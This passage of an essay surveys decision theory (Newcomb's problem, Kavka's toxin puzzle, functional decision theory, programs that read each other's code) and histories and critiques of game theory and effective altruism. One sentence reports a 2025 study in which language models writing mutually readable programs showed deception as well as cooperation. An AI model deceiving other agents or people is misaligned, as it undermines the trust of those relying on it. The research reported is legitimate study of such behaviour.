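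If the other prisoner makes the same choice as you with probability r, then on the evidential calculation leaving the $1,000 is worth r × $1,000,000 and taking it is worth (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. You should therefore leave it if r is above 0.5005, so the other prisoner does not have to be much like you. Lewis would have taken the $1,000 however alike the two prisoners were. He conceded that evidential and causal decision theory both favor taking it if you think the other prisoner's choice is unrelated to yours.

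### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Schelling showed that a person may gain by committing to a threat he would rather not carry out. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) built on Schelling's work by asking whether making such a commitment could be morally right.

Suppose a country can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. The intention would very probably work. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody, so it would be wrong. Kavka assumed that when so much is at stake, the country should do whatever has the highest expected utility, at least if this carries only a small risk of doing something terrible. He drew three conclusions:

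- It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.
- A rational and morally good person cannot form this intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it.
- It can therefore be right for her to try to corrupt herself, so that she becomes someone who would retaliate.

The first conclusion contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend to do wrong. A man who plans to kill his neighbor at the next insult is about as bad as a murderer, even if the insult never comes. Kavka answered that an intention to retaliate is unusual because its purpose is to prevent the attack that would trigger it. The person who forms it may have no desire to retaliate.

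Strategists had suggested making a threat credible by leaving vengeful people, or machines programmed to retaliate, to carry it out. Kavka added a third candidate, the threatener's own future self, altered by something like a reeducation program. He also noticed the awkward consequence that it might be wrong for governments to reform if they already intend to retaliate.

Amadae considers this the most rigorous philosophical analysis of the problem at the time. How much the paradox matters in practice depends on whether bluffing would fail. Kavka thought bluffing would generally be promising, so there would be few real cases of his paradox, but he noted that strategists such as Herman Kahn had insisted on a real intention to carry out the threat.

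In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (1996), Kroon raises the possibility that a genuinely rational agent could not want senseless revenge. Rationality would then have to involve more than serving whatever ends an agent has. Horkheimer had asked for such a conception of reason thirty years before Kavka wrote, though the two discussions developed separately.

### The toxin puzzle and Gauthier's answer

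*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) removed the threat and the moral question. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, a reliable brain scanner finds that you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money. By the afternoon you will already have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. You know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could form the intention.

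In Kavka's story, your son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink the toxin. This is the kind of commitment Schelling described, but the billionaire's contract forbids it. Kavka concluded that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

In "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt an intention, it is also rational to carry it out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nuclear attack would lower a country's utility by 100 units, and that retaliating would lower it by another 20. If the country does not intend to retaliate, the chance of attack is 30 percent and its expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30. If it does, the chance is 5 percent and the expected loss is 0.05 × 120 = 6. The country should therefore adopt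 the intention, and in Gauthier's view it should retaliate if it is attacked, even though this raises its loss from 100 to 120.

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, replied that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, and that the first can be right and the second wrong. It is unfortunate if the right act causes the wrong one, but not contradictory. Lewis's view seems better for a country that has already been attacked, since retaliation can no longer deter anyone. Gauthier's view better explains how a rational person could form the intention at all.

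Lewis also thought the paradox had nothing to do with actual nuclear policy. After an attack, a president would not know how many people had survived, which enemy missiles remained or which way the wind was carrying the fallout. He could never know that retaliation would be useless, and might reasonably hope to destroy the weapons that were left or stop the war. A threat to do only what seemed right at the time would be frightening enough. Lewis feared that philosophers would discuss the paradox because it was fascinating, and that people would then mistake it for reality.

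In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), Gauthier gave up part of his position and held that a person should carry out a plan only if she still expects to do better than if she had never adopted it. Someone who promises a reward for help and then gets the help meets this condition, but a country whose threat has failed does not, because it would have been no worse off without the threat.

### Functional decision theory

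Yudkowsky had developed a theory of such cases by 2010. The best-known version is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the alignment organization Yudkowsky co-founded. The paper documents the theory's descent from the philosophical debate, citing Gauthier's 1994 paper as a forerunner and discussing Nozick's problem and Lewis's argument at length.

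All three decision theories maximize expected utility and differ in what the agent imagines when she considers an act:

| Theory | What the agent asks | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | What should I expect if I learn that I did this? | One box |
| Causal | What would this act bring about? | Both boxes |
| Functional | What would happen if my decision procedure produced this answer? | One box |

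Yudkowsky and Soares compare the predictor to a second calculator. Two working calculators give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048, even on opposite sides of the world, because they compute the same function. If the predictor has an accurate model of how you decide, you and she also compute the same function. So if you imagine yourself taking both boxes, you must also imagine that she predicted it.

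The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting a variable X to a value x and changing only what depends on X. A causal agent chooses the act a with the highest expected utility given do(Act = a). A functional agent replaces Act with a variable for the output of her own decision procedure. Her physical act and any accurate prediction of that act both depend on this variable.

Unlike an evidential agent, a functional agent does not act on every correlation. Suppose your house has a 1 percent chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who knows whether you have termites sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if you have no termites and will pay, or have termites and will refuse. An evidential agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would prove that she has no termites. Causal and functional agents refuse, because paying cannot affect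 whether they have termites. Agents who pay lose an average of $10,990 (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000), while agents who refuse lose an average of $10,000.

The two disagree about a blackmail case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015). A blackmailer knows a secret that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She writes a program that will publish the secret unless the victim pays $1,000 within a day, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She therefore runs it only if she predicts the victim will pay.

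A causal agent who receives the blackmail letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. The blackmailer can predict this, and so runs the program. A functional agent compares two policies. If her policy is to pay, she will be blackmailed and lose $1,000. If her policy is to refuse, the blackmailer will run the program only by mistake. If this happens 0.09 percent of the time, refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, less than the $1,000 she would lose by paying, so she refuses even after receiving the letter.

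Whether the functional agent pays depends heavily on how accurately the blackmailer predicts refusals. If the blackmailer is wrong about more than 0.1 percent of refusers, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, and the agent pays. At an error rate of 1 percent, refusing would cost an average of $10,000.

The same reasoning applies to Kavka's cases. A functional agent would drink the toxin if the scanner works by predicting what she will do, because she gets the million only if her decision procedure leads her to drink. In the nuclear example, if the enemy accurately models how the country decides, she would retaliate, because a policy of retaliation has an expected loss of 6, compared with 30 without it. Gauthier held this view in 1984 but had abandoned it by the time of the paper that Yudkowsky and Soares cite.

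### Objections and replies

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, published the best-known criticism of functional decision theory on LessWrong in 2019. In his example, you must take one of two boxes. The right box costs you $100. The left box contains a bomb that you can see and that will kill you if you take the box. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes the box with the bomb to save $100.

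Defenders reply that agents who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it, so they almost always save $100 and survive. Someone choosing a policy before the prediction would therefore choose to take the left box. But the person in MacAskill's example can already see the bomb, and it doesn't help her that people like her usually don't. Lewis's reply to Gauthier applies here too, because it may be good to be the kind of agent who takes the left box and still wrong to take it.

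MacAskill also doubted that there is always a fact about which function a physical process computes. An agent following functional decision theory takes one box if the predictor simulates her in detail, because the simulation runs her decision procedure, but takes both if the predictor judges her only by her birthplace. Across a series of equally accurate predictors whose methods gradually become more detailed, her choice has to change at some point.

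Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for discovering which things depend on a decision procedure, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The theory also requires an agent to imagine a logically impossible case, in which a mathematical function gives an answer it does not actually give. They reply that mathematicians often reason usefully about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. They also have not precisely defined the "fair" problems on which they expect their theory to do best.

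Threats create a further problem when both sides reason this way. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo called this problem a commitment race, in which each agent tries to be the first to commit to never backing down. If both make that commitment, they get the disaster that Schelling warned about.

Causal decision theory has its own weakness, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described in 2021. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each and lets you buy at most one. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. Since she predicted at most one purchase, at least one box contains money. You must therefore think that one of them is at least 50 percent likely to contain $3. Its expected value is at least $1.50, so a causal agent buys it. But buyers find money only 25 percent of the time, so they pay $1 for an average of 75 cents.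 This is a strong objection to causal decision theory, but it does not show that functional decision theory is right, since an evidential agent would also decline the offer.

### Programs that read each other's code

Programs can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma if each can read the other's code before it moves. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another. But an extra space in one program's code would make both programs defect.

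Patrick LaVictoire, Yudkowsky, Christiano and colleagues found a sturdier method in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that two FairBots cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Löb proved that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

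Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. The programs then find the proof and cooperate, even if different programmers wrote them differently.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but exploits unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld later replaced the proofs with simulation. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 5 percent, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and both cooperate.

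These results concern short programs with exact rules, and a large neural network is much harder to read. In 2021 James Bell and colleagues studied agents that learn by methods such as Q-learning when rewards depend on predictions of the agent's policy. Such an agent can settle only on a policy whose actions are the best available given that policy, which in Newcomb's problem means taking both boxes. In contrast to these agents, the more capable language models tended to favor evidential reasoning when Oesterheld and colleagues tested many models in 2024 with written questions about Newcomb-like problems. In 2025 Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs that could read each other, and observed both cooperation and deception.

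### Is this still the Cold War agent?

Functional decision theory rejects the dominance argument, in which each prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma treats the other's choice as fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent cooperates with a psychological twin because "My twin and I follow the same course of reasoning". Amadae compares her to a prisoner who expects two rational people in the same position to choose alike.

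An agent who follows functional decision theory cooperates because she would be "personally better off", unlike prisoners who stay silent out of honor or as members of a team. She has no reason to cooperate with someone whose decision is unrelated to hers. The American and Soviet governments did not run the same decision procedure, so the theory would not by itself have ended the arms race. *Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality* takes the agent's utility function as given, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

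Work on programs that read each other's code stays even closer to the older theory. Tennenholtz's solution is a Nash equilibrium in a game where the players choose programs instead of moves. This continues Schelling's project with a better commitment device. The players still cannot sign an enforceable contract, but each is committed by a program whose code the others can read.

### Dupuy and the catastrophe that has to seem certain

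The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who taught at the École Polytechnique and Stanford, used Newcomb's problem to criticize technological society. He had worked with Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial institutions, and drew on Hans Jonas and Günther Anders, two students of Heidegger who wrote about the dangers of technology. He also knew game theory and the deterrence literature well.

In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), Dupuy argued that people know about coming disasters but do not believe in them. They picture the future as a set of branches, and a disaster on one branch does not seem real. If a prophet warns them and they prevent the disaster, the prophecy turns out to be false.

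Dupuy answered with a second way of thinking about time, in which people treat the future as fixed and the past as depending on what they do. One-boxers think this way, while two-boxers think in the first way. He took his example of one-boxers, the Calvinists, from Max Weber. They believed God had already decided whom to save and that no work could change this, yet they worked hard because hard work was a sign of being saved.

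On this second view, a forecast has to remain true after people have heard it and reacted. French economic planners tried to meet this condition after the Second World War by forecasting growth attractive and credible enough that companies would invest and make it happen. Dupuy wanted people to do the reverse with disasters, by announcing a future so repellent and credible that everyone would act to prevent it. But people can't foresee a future they are certain to prevent. He concluded that some small possibility of the disaster has to remain, and that nuclear deterrence works only because an accident could always start a nuclear war. Schelling had also relied on accidents in his account of threats that leave something to chance, but Dupuy thought this dependence showed how precarious the nuclear peace was.

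It is hard to say how Dupuy's small possibility differs from an ordinary low probability, which he thought people ignore. His idea about prediction is more definite. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), Ghislain Fourny, Stéphane Reiche and Dupuy applied it to games in which players take turns and predict each other perfectly. They proved that each such game has exactly one solution, and that no other outcome would be better for all the players.

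Dupuy used the mathematics of strategy and the continental critique of technology in the same argument, though his sources on technology were mostly outside the Frankfurt School. Yudkowsky and Soares also defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but this is only a resemblance, and they do not cite him.

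## Historians trace game theory to the bomb and the market, 2002–2018

By the 1990s most people who learned game theory met it in an economics textbook, as mathematics with a few famous inventors. Economists had mostly written the history of their field the same way, crediting great men and relying on their published work, as Weintraub (2016) complains in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*. Historians then began to read the letters, contracts and committee papers. They found military money in many places but disagreed about what it had changed.

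### The economic agent as a computer

In *Machine Dreams* (2002), the historian of economics Philip Mirowski argued that World War II changed economists' picture of a person. Earlier economists had described a consumer who balanced her desires much as a physical body balances the forces on it. Economists at RAND and the Cowles Commission described her as an information processor that receives signals, computes and responds. Mirowski traced this picture to von Neumann and to wartime research that treated people and machines as parts of one system. Norbert Wiener, for example, had tried to predict the path of an enemy bomber by modeling the plane and its pilot together.

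Von Neumann later turned from games to automata, and Mirowski thought economists should have followed him and studied markets as machines, instead of treating each trader as a computer. He discussed a 1993 experiment that suggests what this might mean. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder let simple programs trade in an auction by naming random prices, barring them only from trading at a loss. The programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as people did, so the result must have been due mostly to the rules of the auction.

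Mirowski showed in detail how the military, economists and computer builders were connected. It is less clear that the military produced the textbook rational agent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the agent to have consistent preferences, but not to compute anything. Herbert Simon's agent does process information, with limited time and memory, but Simon proposed it as an alternative to the maximizer.

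### A defense against communism

*Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* (2003), by the political theorist S. M. Amadae, emphasizes politics, presenting rational choice theory as American liberals' answer to Marxism. The book won a prize from the American Political Science Association. Arrow had proved that a group may have no coherent preferences even if all its members do, so the working class may have no well-defined will for a party to represent. Economists and political scientists such as James Buchanan and William Riker went on to analyze constitutions and elections in terms of individual preferences alone.

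This defense was awkward because Arrow's theorem equally undermines the idea that a democracy expresses the will of the people. Riker accepted this and argued that elections are valuable only because they let voters remove bad officials. The theory also made it hard to explain why anyone votes. If one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth $10,000 to a voter, her vote is worth a tenth of a cent.

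The philosopher John McCumber argued in *Time in the Ditch* (2001) and *The Philosophy Scare* (2016) that philosophy departments under anticommunist pressure favored rational choice theory and a philosophy of science modeled on physics because both looked politically neutral, which left Hegelians, Marxists and existentialists with less influence. In 1949 the University of Washington dismissed the philosopher Herbert Phillips for belonging to the Communist Party. Its president, Raymond Allen, argued that a Communist could not freely seek the truth, and he soon became chancellor of UCLA.

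In 2017, Joel Katzav and Krist Vaesen instead credited much of the rise of analytic philosophy in America to its promotion by the editors of one leading journal, *The Philosophical Review*. Formal philosophy also gave philosophers little protection from suspicion, since the FBI investigated the logician Rudolf Carnap. But the historian George Reisch, who described that investigation, thought the Cold War had driven politics out of the philosophy of science, which partly supports McCumber. The case for rational choice in particular is weaker. It was never the core of most philosophy departments, and the best-known philosopher to use it, John Rawls, did so in 1971 to argue that inequalities must benefit the worst off.

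### Rules in place of judgment

*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* describes a change in reasoning from judgment to rules. The cases it groups under Cold War rationality vary widely. One is the Berlin airlift of 1948–49, which cost 14 percent of the Air Force's budget, according to Weintraub. George Dantzig had formulated linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources, in the summer of 1947. Air Force planners applied this way of thinking to the airlift, where a crew that flew coal today could not train new crews for next month. Their computers could not yet handle the full optimization, so they used simpler step-by-step procedures.

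Another case, the work of the Harvard psychologist Robert Freed Bales, involved no optimizing. Bales put three or four people in a room, and observers sorted every remark into one of twelve categories, such as "Shows Tension" and "Gives Opinion". He believed that all small groups pass through the same phases of orientation, evaluation and control. The Air Force hired him at RAND, and he thought his scheme could also describe how an air defense system tracks an enemy plane.

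Van Dongen admired the book but thought it left largely unexplained why people expected these methods to work in a war room when they had few practical successes. He suggested, only as a hypothesis, that officials liked the conclusions. Niels Bohr urged governments to share nuclear knowledge, and Churchill considered him a security risk. Von Neumann's committee recommended long-range nuclear missiles in 1954, and Eisenhower gave him a medal. Comparing the two men can't test the hypothesis, because their personalities were so different. Anatol Rapoport is a better comparison, because he used the same mathematics as the strategists to criticize deterrence and had far less influence in Washington.

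*The World the Game Theorists Made* (2015), by Paul Erickson, that book's first author, follows game theory from one field to the next. Erickson found that people took particular tools, such as the payoff table, and gave them new meanings. Biologists changed the meanings most radically. Suppose animals compete for food worth 4 offspring. "Hawks" fight for it, while "doves" share it with other doves but flee from hawks, leaving them all the food. When two hawks meet, one wins the 4 and the other is injured and loses 10, so each averages −3. Two doves get 2 each. If 40 percent of the animals are hawks, a hawk averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 and a dove averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so neither type spreads.

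Game theory can describe an equilibrium among animals that do not reason or choose, so it is hard to argue that the theory always involves a Cold War idea of reason. Amadae thinks it involves a picture of life as competition instead, and one part of her next book deals with evolution.

### Amadae's argument from the bomb to the market

*Prisoners of Reason* makes the most ambitious of these arguments. Amadae begins by claiming that game theory cannot treat a promise, a duty or fair play as a reason to act, because each player judges only outcomes, on a single scale, and maximizes alone. In her view, students who master the Prisoner's Dilemma learn to regard other motives as mistakes.

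Game theorists reply that payoffs can include moral concern. Suppose a player gets 4 for cheating a partner who cooperates, and 3 if both cooperate. If she has promised to cooperate, and guilt lowers her payoff from cheating a faithful partner by 2, then cheating is worth only 2 and she will keep her word as long as she expects him to keep his. But a large enough reward still outweighs the promise. If the reward for cheating rises from 4 to 6, she cheats. A game theorist could make the guilt larger, but the continuity axiom does not allow it to be infinite. She must be willing to accept some risk of breaking the promise for any gain, however small. People ordinarily accept such risks, as when someone who has promised to meet a friend stops for coffee on the way.

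The reply also limits what game theory can predict. If the payoffs can include loyalty, honor and the way an outcome came about, the theory no longer predicts that prisoners will confess, only that they will do whatever they most prefer. Amadae's complaint is therefore a fair criticism of textbooks that count only years in jail or dollars, but it does not apply to the axioms in general. The philosopher Gerald Gaus, who is friendly to game theory, made a similar distinction in an endorsement on Amadae's website, praising her account of the narrow view of motives with which game theory "has been too-often associated".

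Amadae argues that Schelling used the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1960 to defend mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. He assumed that both governments wanted peace. But neither could be sure that the other did, so he planned for the worst case, in which each would rather dominate than cooperate.

*Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) disputes this reading of Schelling. Schelling introduced the idea of a stable nuclear balance in his 1958 paper on surprise attack. Wilson points out that halfway through the paper, Schelling dropped the game and used a different model. Schelling had trained as a Keynesian economist, and he treated fear much as Keynes treated spending. In Keynes's theory, new spending raises incomes, which raises spending again by a smaller amount, until the economy settles down.

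In a simplified version with invented figures, each government has a 2 percent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and adds half the chance it thinks the other will attack. Both chances rise from 2 percent to 3, then to 3.5, and settle at 4. If each government adds nine tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 20 percent. If each adds all of it, they keep rising until war is certain. Weapons that can survive an attack make the balance more stable because each side has less need to react to the other.

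Schelling's best-known illustration doesn't fit the Prisoner's Dilemma either. Isaac (2018) retells it in *Strategy as Intellectual History*, a review of Amadae's book and of a study of Albert Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta. A homeowner with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot out of fear that the other is about to. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each would want to shoot even if he knew the other would not. Isaac thought both books had found central themes of postwar political thought in the history of strategy. The story shows why that history matters, because governments can reduce fear by protecting their weapons, but that doesn't solve the problem if each side wants to dominate.

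### Did game theory produce a nuclear doctrine?

The third step in Amadae's argument is that her opponents' own theory defeats MAD. As Schelling himself had described, a government has no reason to carry out a costly threat once it has failed. In *Deterrence*, a chapter of the book, Amadae (2015) compares this problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who promises to cooperate has no reason to do so once her partner has. She concludes that strategists who accepted this logic had only one credible posture left, nuclear utilization targeting selection (NUTS), which meant preparing to fight and win at every level, including a long nuclear war.

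In January 1974 President Nixon, whose defense secretary was James Schlesinger, signed a memorandum calling for plans for limited nuclear attacks. The United States would spare some targets that Soviet leaders valued so that it could still threaten to destroy them. Jimmy Carter came to office hoping to end the arms race, yet in 1980 he signed Presidential Directive 59, which prepared the country to fight a nuclear war lasting weeks or months. Amadae thinks Carter's conscience made it harder for him to deter an attack, because nobody could believe he would order a massacre in revenge.

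Brian Auten offers another explanation in a book on Carter that Amadae discusses. He argued that Carter's advisers came to favor a harder line as they learned more about the balance of power. Amadae replies that they had adopted Schlesinger's doctrine, not discovered a fact. The podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026) summarizes the historian Francis Gavin's view that political constraints drove America's nuclear posture, and that mutual vulnerability conflicted with its promises to defend its allies. West Germans had reason to doubt that an American president would risk New York for Hamburg. A president who wanted to reassure them would have been tempted to seek nuclear superiority even without the Prisoner's Dilemma.

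Some of Amadae's own evidence also suggests that game theory was not the cause. She reports that most of the military targets had been in the American war plan since 1962, so the 1974 doctrine partly caught up with existing practice. Holding targets hostage for later bargaining also seems to apply Schelling's ideas about coercion. Gavin found contradictions between Schelling's writings on coercion and those on arms control. If the same theorist can support both postures, his theory did not determine either. According to Wilson, strategists quickly adopted the idea of stability because it justified weapons policies they already preferred.

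Amadae reports that researchers at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency used the Prisoner's Dilemma to model Nixon's choice about escalation in Vietnam. So officials did use the game, but on a different question from the one PD 59 answered.

### From deterrence to the market

The last step applies the same model of the agent to civilian life. Amadae uses "neoliberalism" for a political theory in which people bargain by threatening harm and keep agreements only when they are enforced. She contrasts it with Adam Smith's classical liberalism, in which people who expect others to respect their rights are inclined to respect others' rights too. From the 1970s, theorists modeled ordinary exchange as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, while Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one. Each would most like to have both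 caps. Each does better by keeping their own cap whatever the other does, although both would gain from a swap.

The formal agent is the same in both cases, which makes this a documented descent. But the problem is much older than the bomb. In 1651 Thomas Hobbes answered an imaginary fool who asked why he should keep an agreement when he could gain by breaking it. Isaac also points to another route, which the historian Richard Tuck described. Political scientists borrowed from economics the assumption of perfect competition, in which each seller is too small to affect the price. Suppose a lobbying campaign would earn each of 10,000 farmers $500 if it succeeded, and one farmer's $50 contribution raises its chance of success by 1 in 10,000. The farmer, who has no enemy and threatens nobody, keeps his money because his contribution is worth only 5 cents to him.

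This makes nuclear strategy one of several sources of the neoliberal citizen. Amadae's case is better as a criticism of how people use the model. In a later note on her book, she accepts that orthodox game theory is useful for understanding systems governed by strategic competition. She objects to building institutions on the assumption that such competition governs everything, because those institutions may leave people little reason to trust one another.

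### What the analysts thought they were doing

William Thomas questioned the style of these histories in *Rational Action* (2015), which follows operations research, systems analysis and related fields in Britain and the United States from 1940 to 1960. According to a review of the book in *Reviews in History*, he objected to "morality tales" in which a naive faith in science leads to disaster, and he found the same pattern in Marcuse. The analysts he studied knew the limits of their methods. Blackett insisted in 1941 that military officers, not scientists, decided what counted as a more rational decision. Systems analysts at RAND reasoned that officers already followed some implicit logic, and used mathematics to look for errors in it.

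Operations researchers also disagreed about the scope of their work. In 1957 Russell Ackoff, president of the Operations Research Society of America, urged his colleagues to take on national planning. Charles Hitch of RAND answered that they were better suited to "lower-level problems". Most of the profession agreed with Hitch, and by 1970 Ackoff had declared the field scientifically dead.

Thomas's evidence seriously challenges the claim that these analysts wanted to replace judgment with calculation. It is a weaker challenge to Amadae's account of nuclear doctrine under Nixon and Carter, because Thomas's book mainly covers the years up to the early 1960s. It also doesn't answer Horkheimer, because Blackett's modesty consisted of taking the military's ends as given and helping to achieve them, which is instrumental reason in an ordinary, decent form.

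Historians of social science also disagree about how government funding affected research. In *Critically Rethinking Cold War Social Science*, Schrader explains that some think funding determined and distorted what researchers found, while dissenters who have worked in the archives see little correspondence between the two. Schrader suspects the dissenters of reviving an old dispute with the New Left. RAND is still a good example for their side, because it supported both Bellman's work on optimization and Simon's alternative to it.

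### Which historians write about AI

None of these books is about alignment, and the historians have mostly left others to connect their work with AI safety. Thomas and McCumber wrote about institutions and professions. Erickson and his co-authors discussed computers and algorithms at length, and one of them, Lorraine Daston, took up the subject again in *Rules* (2022), a history that runs from monastic rules to algorithms.

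Mirowski and Amadae dealt with AI more directly. Mirowski's *Machine Dreams* covers Turing, Simon and automata, and Amadae quotes his remark that people now commonly believe "the mind is nothing more than a machine". In her 2018 chapter on computable rationality, she argues that game theory erased the difference between human and artificial intelligence by defining choice as a procedure that anyone or anything could carry out without understanding it. She connects this with nuclear command, where planners wanted instructions complete enough to work without the people who give the orders, since a war might kill them.

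Amadae's argument shows that an agent can follow such a procedure without understanding it, but not that every agent who follows it lacks understanding, since an accountant and a calculator can add up the same column. She had discussed the subject in "The Computability of Rational Choice" (2016), which her list of publications places in the proceedings of a conference on robots and philosophy. In 2019 she and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published a chapter on how machine learning could increase the risk of nuclear war.

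## Critical theorists on effective altruism's expected values, 2015 to now

Amadae objected that game theorists judge every act by its outcome, on a single scale. Effective altruists choose charities, careers and research projects in much the same way, and since 2015 philosophers and sociologists have attacked their calculations. These criticisms often resemble Horkheimer's, but few of the critics took them from him.

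### From bed nets to extinction

In *Doing Good Better* (2015), MacAskill measured benefits in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year with an illness as less. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan goes through one of the comparisons in her review of the book, *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*. A year of untreated AIDS counts as 0.5, a year of AIDS with antiretroviral drugs as 0.9 and a year of blindness as 0.4. For a 40-year-old with AIDS, the drugs improve five years by 0.4 each and add five more years at 0.9, which makes 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 QALYs. A cure for a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70 improves 50 years by 0.6 each, or 30 QALYs. If the treatments cost the same, the cure for blindness does more good.

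Effective altruists also ask what would have happened anyway. MacAskill estimated that a doctor in a poor country might save 300 lives in a 40-year career, but that another doctor would have saved most of them if she had not. A financier who gave $50,000 a year to buy bed nets against malaria, at $3,400 per life saved, would save about 580 people who would otherwise have died.

The charity evaluator GiveWell uses the same reasoning for much larger sums. *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a grant of $276 million for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell thinks half of these nets would not otherwise reach anyone, and expects the grant to prevent about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 each. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2024), on an earlier grant, estimates that nets are 9 to 19 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. That comparison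 requires judging how much extra income is worth as much as a child's life.

Longtermists add people who have not been born. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated that there could be 10⁵² future lives if humanity settles other star systems and learns to run human minds on computers. Even if this estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being correct, the expected number is 10⁵⁰. He then imagined reducing the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰:

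10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom gave the result of his expected value calculation as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰. A reader who could not reproduce his result wrote *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a post on an effective altruism forum. The discrepancy does not affect his conclusion, since either number is far larger than the eight billion people now alive. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves writes more cautiously that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by even a tiny amount "could plausibly score very highly" in expected value.

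The calculation assumes that if humanity survives now, it will probably survive for a very long time. Suppose instead that every century carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect to last four more centuries, or five if we remove this century's risk completely. The gain is one century of human life, which is enormous but far less than 10⁵⁰ lives. Longtermists therefore tend to argue that the present is unusually dangerous and that the danger will pass. Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired effective altruism, doubts this. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) quotes his argument that helping people escape poverty will have been good whether or not this century is decisive.

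### Srinivasan on power

Srinivasan's main objection is that MacAskill treats the world's institutions as fixed and asks only what one more person can add. He says little about debt, trade, war or the exploitation of workers, which help keep people poor. She concludes that effective altruism does not try to understand power "except to better align itself with it".

MacAskill had applied his method to politics when he helped an Oxford student decide whether to run for Parliament. He started from the historical odds that someone like her would succeed, which were one in thirty. He then estimated how much money an average member influences, and valued her attempt at £8 million. Srinivasan asked how anyone could do the same for a would-be revolutionary, who hopes to create a society unlike any on record.

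Srinivasan conceded that effective altruists could in principle support a revolution, since they are committed to whatever does the most good. In 2018 the philosopher Brian Berkey developed this into a reply, arguing that effective altruists already have a reason to change an institution if that would do more good than buying bed nets. He added that it is hard to see why they should prefer changing it if that would do less good.

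Suppose a $10 million campaign has a 1 percent chance of getting a poor country's debts canceled, which would pay for clinics that save 500,000 people. On average the campaign saves 5,000 lives at $2,000 each, which is less than bed nets cost per life saved. If the chance is really 0.1 percent, each life costs $20,000, far more than with bed nets. Berkey is right that the method allows political work. But nobody can measure that probability, and Srinivasan argued that in such cases effective altruists have to rely on ordinary political judgment like everyone else.

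Srinivasan also objected to MacAskill's impartiality. He had visited a hospital in Ethiopia for women with fistulas, an injury from childbirth, and had hugged some of the patients. He decided not to support its main charity because he had met these women only by chance and could help others more cheaply. Srinivasan replied that we meet our friends by chance too, and that we should comfort a grieving friend because she is our friend, even if we could spend the evening earning money for mosquito nets.

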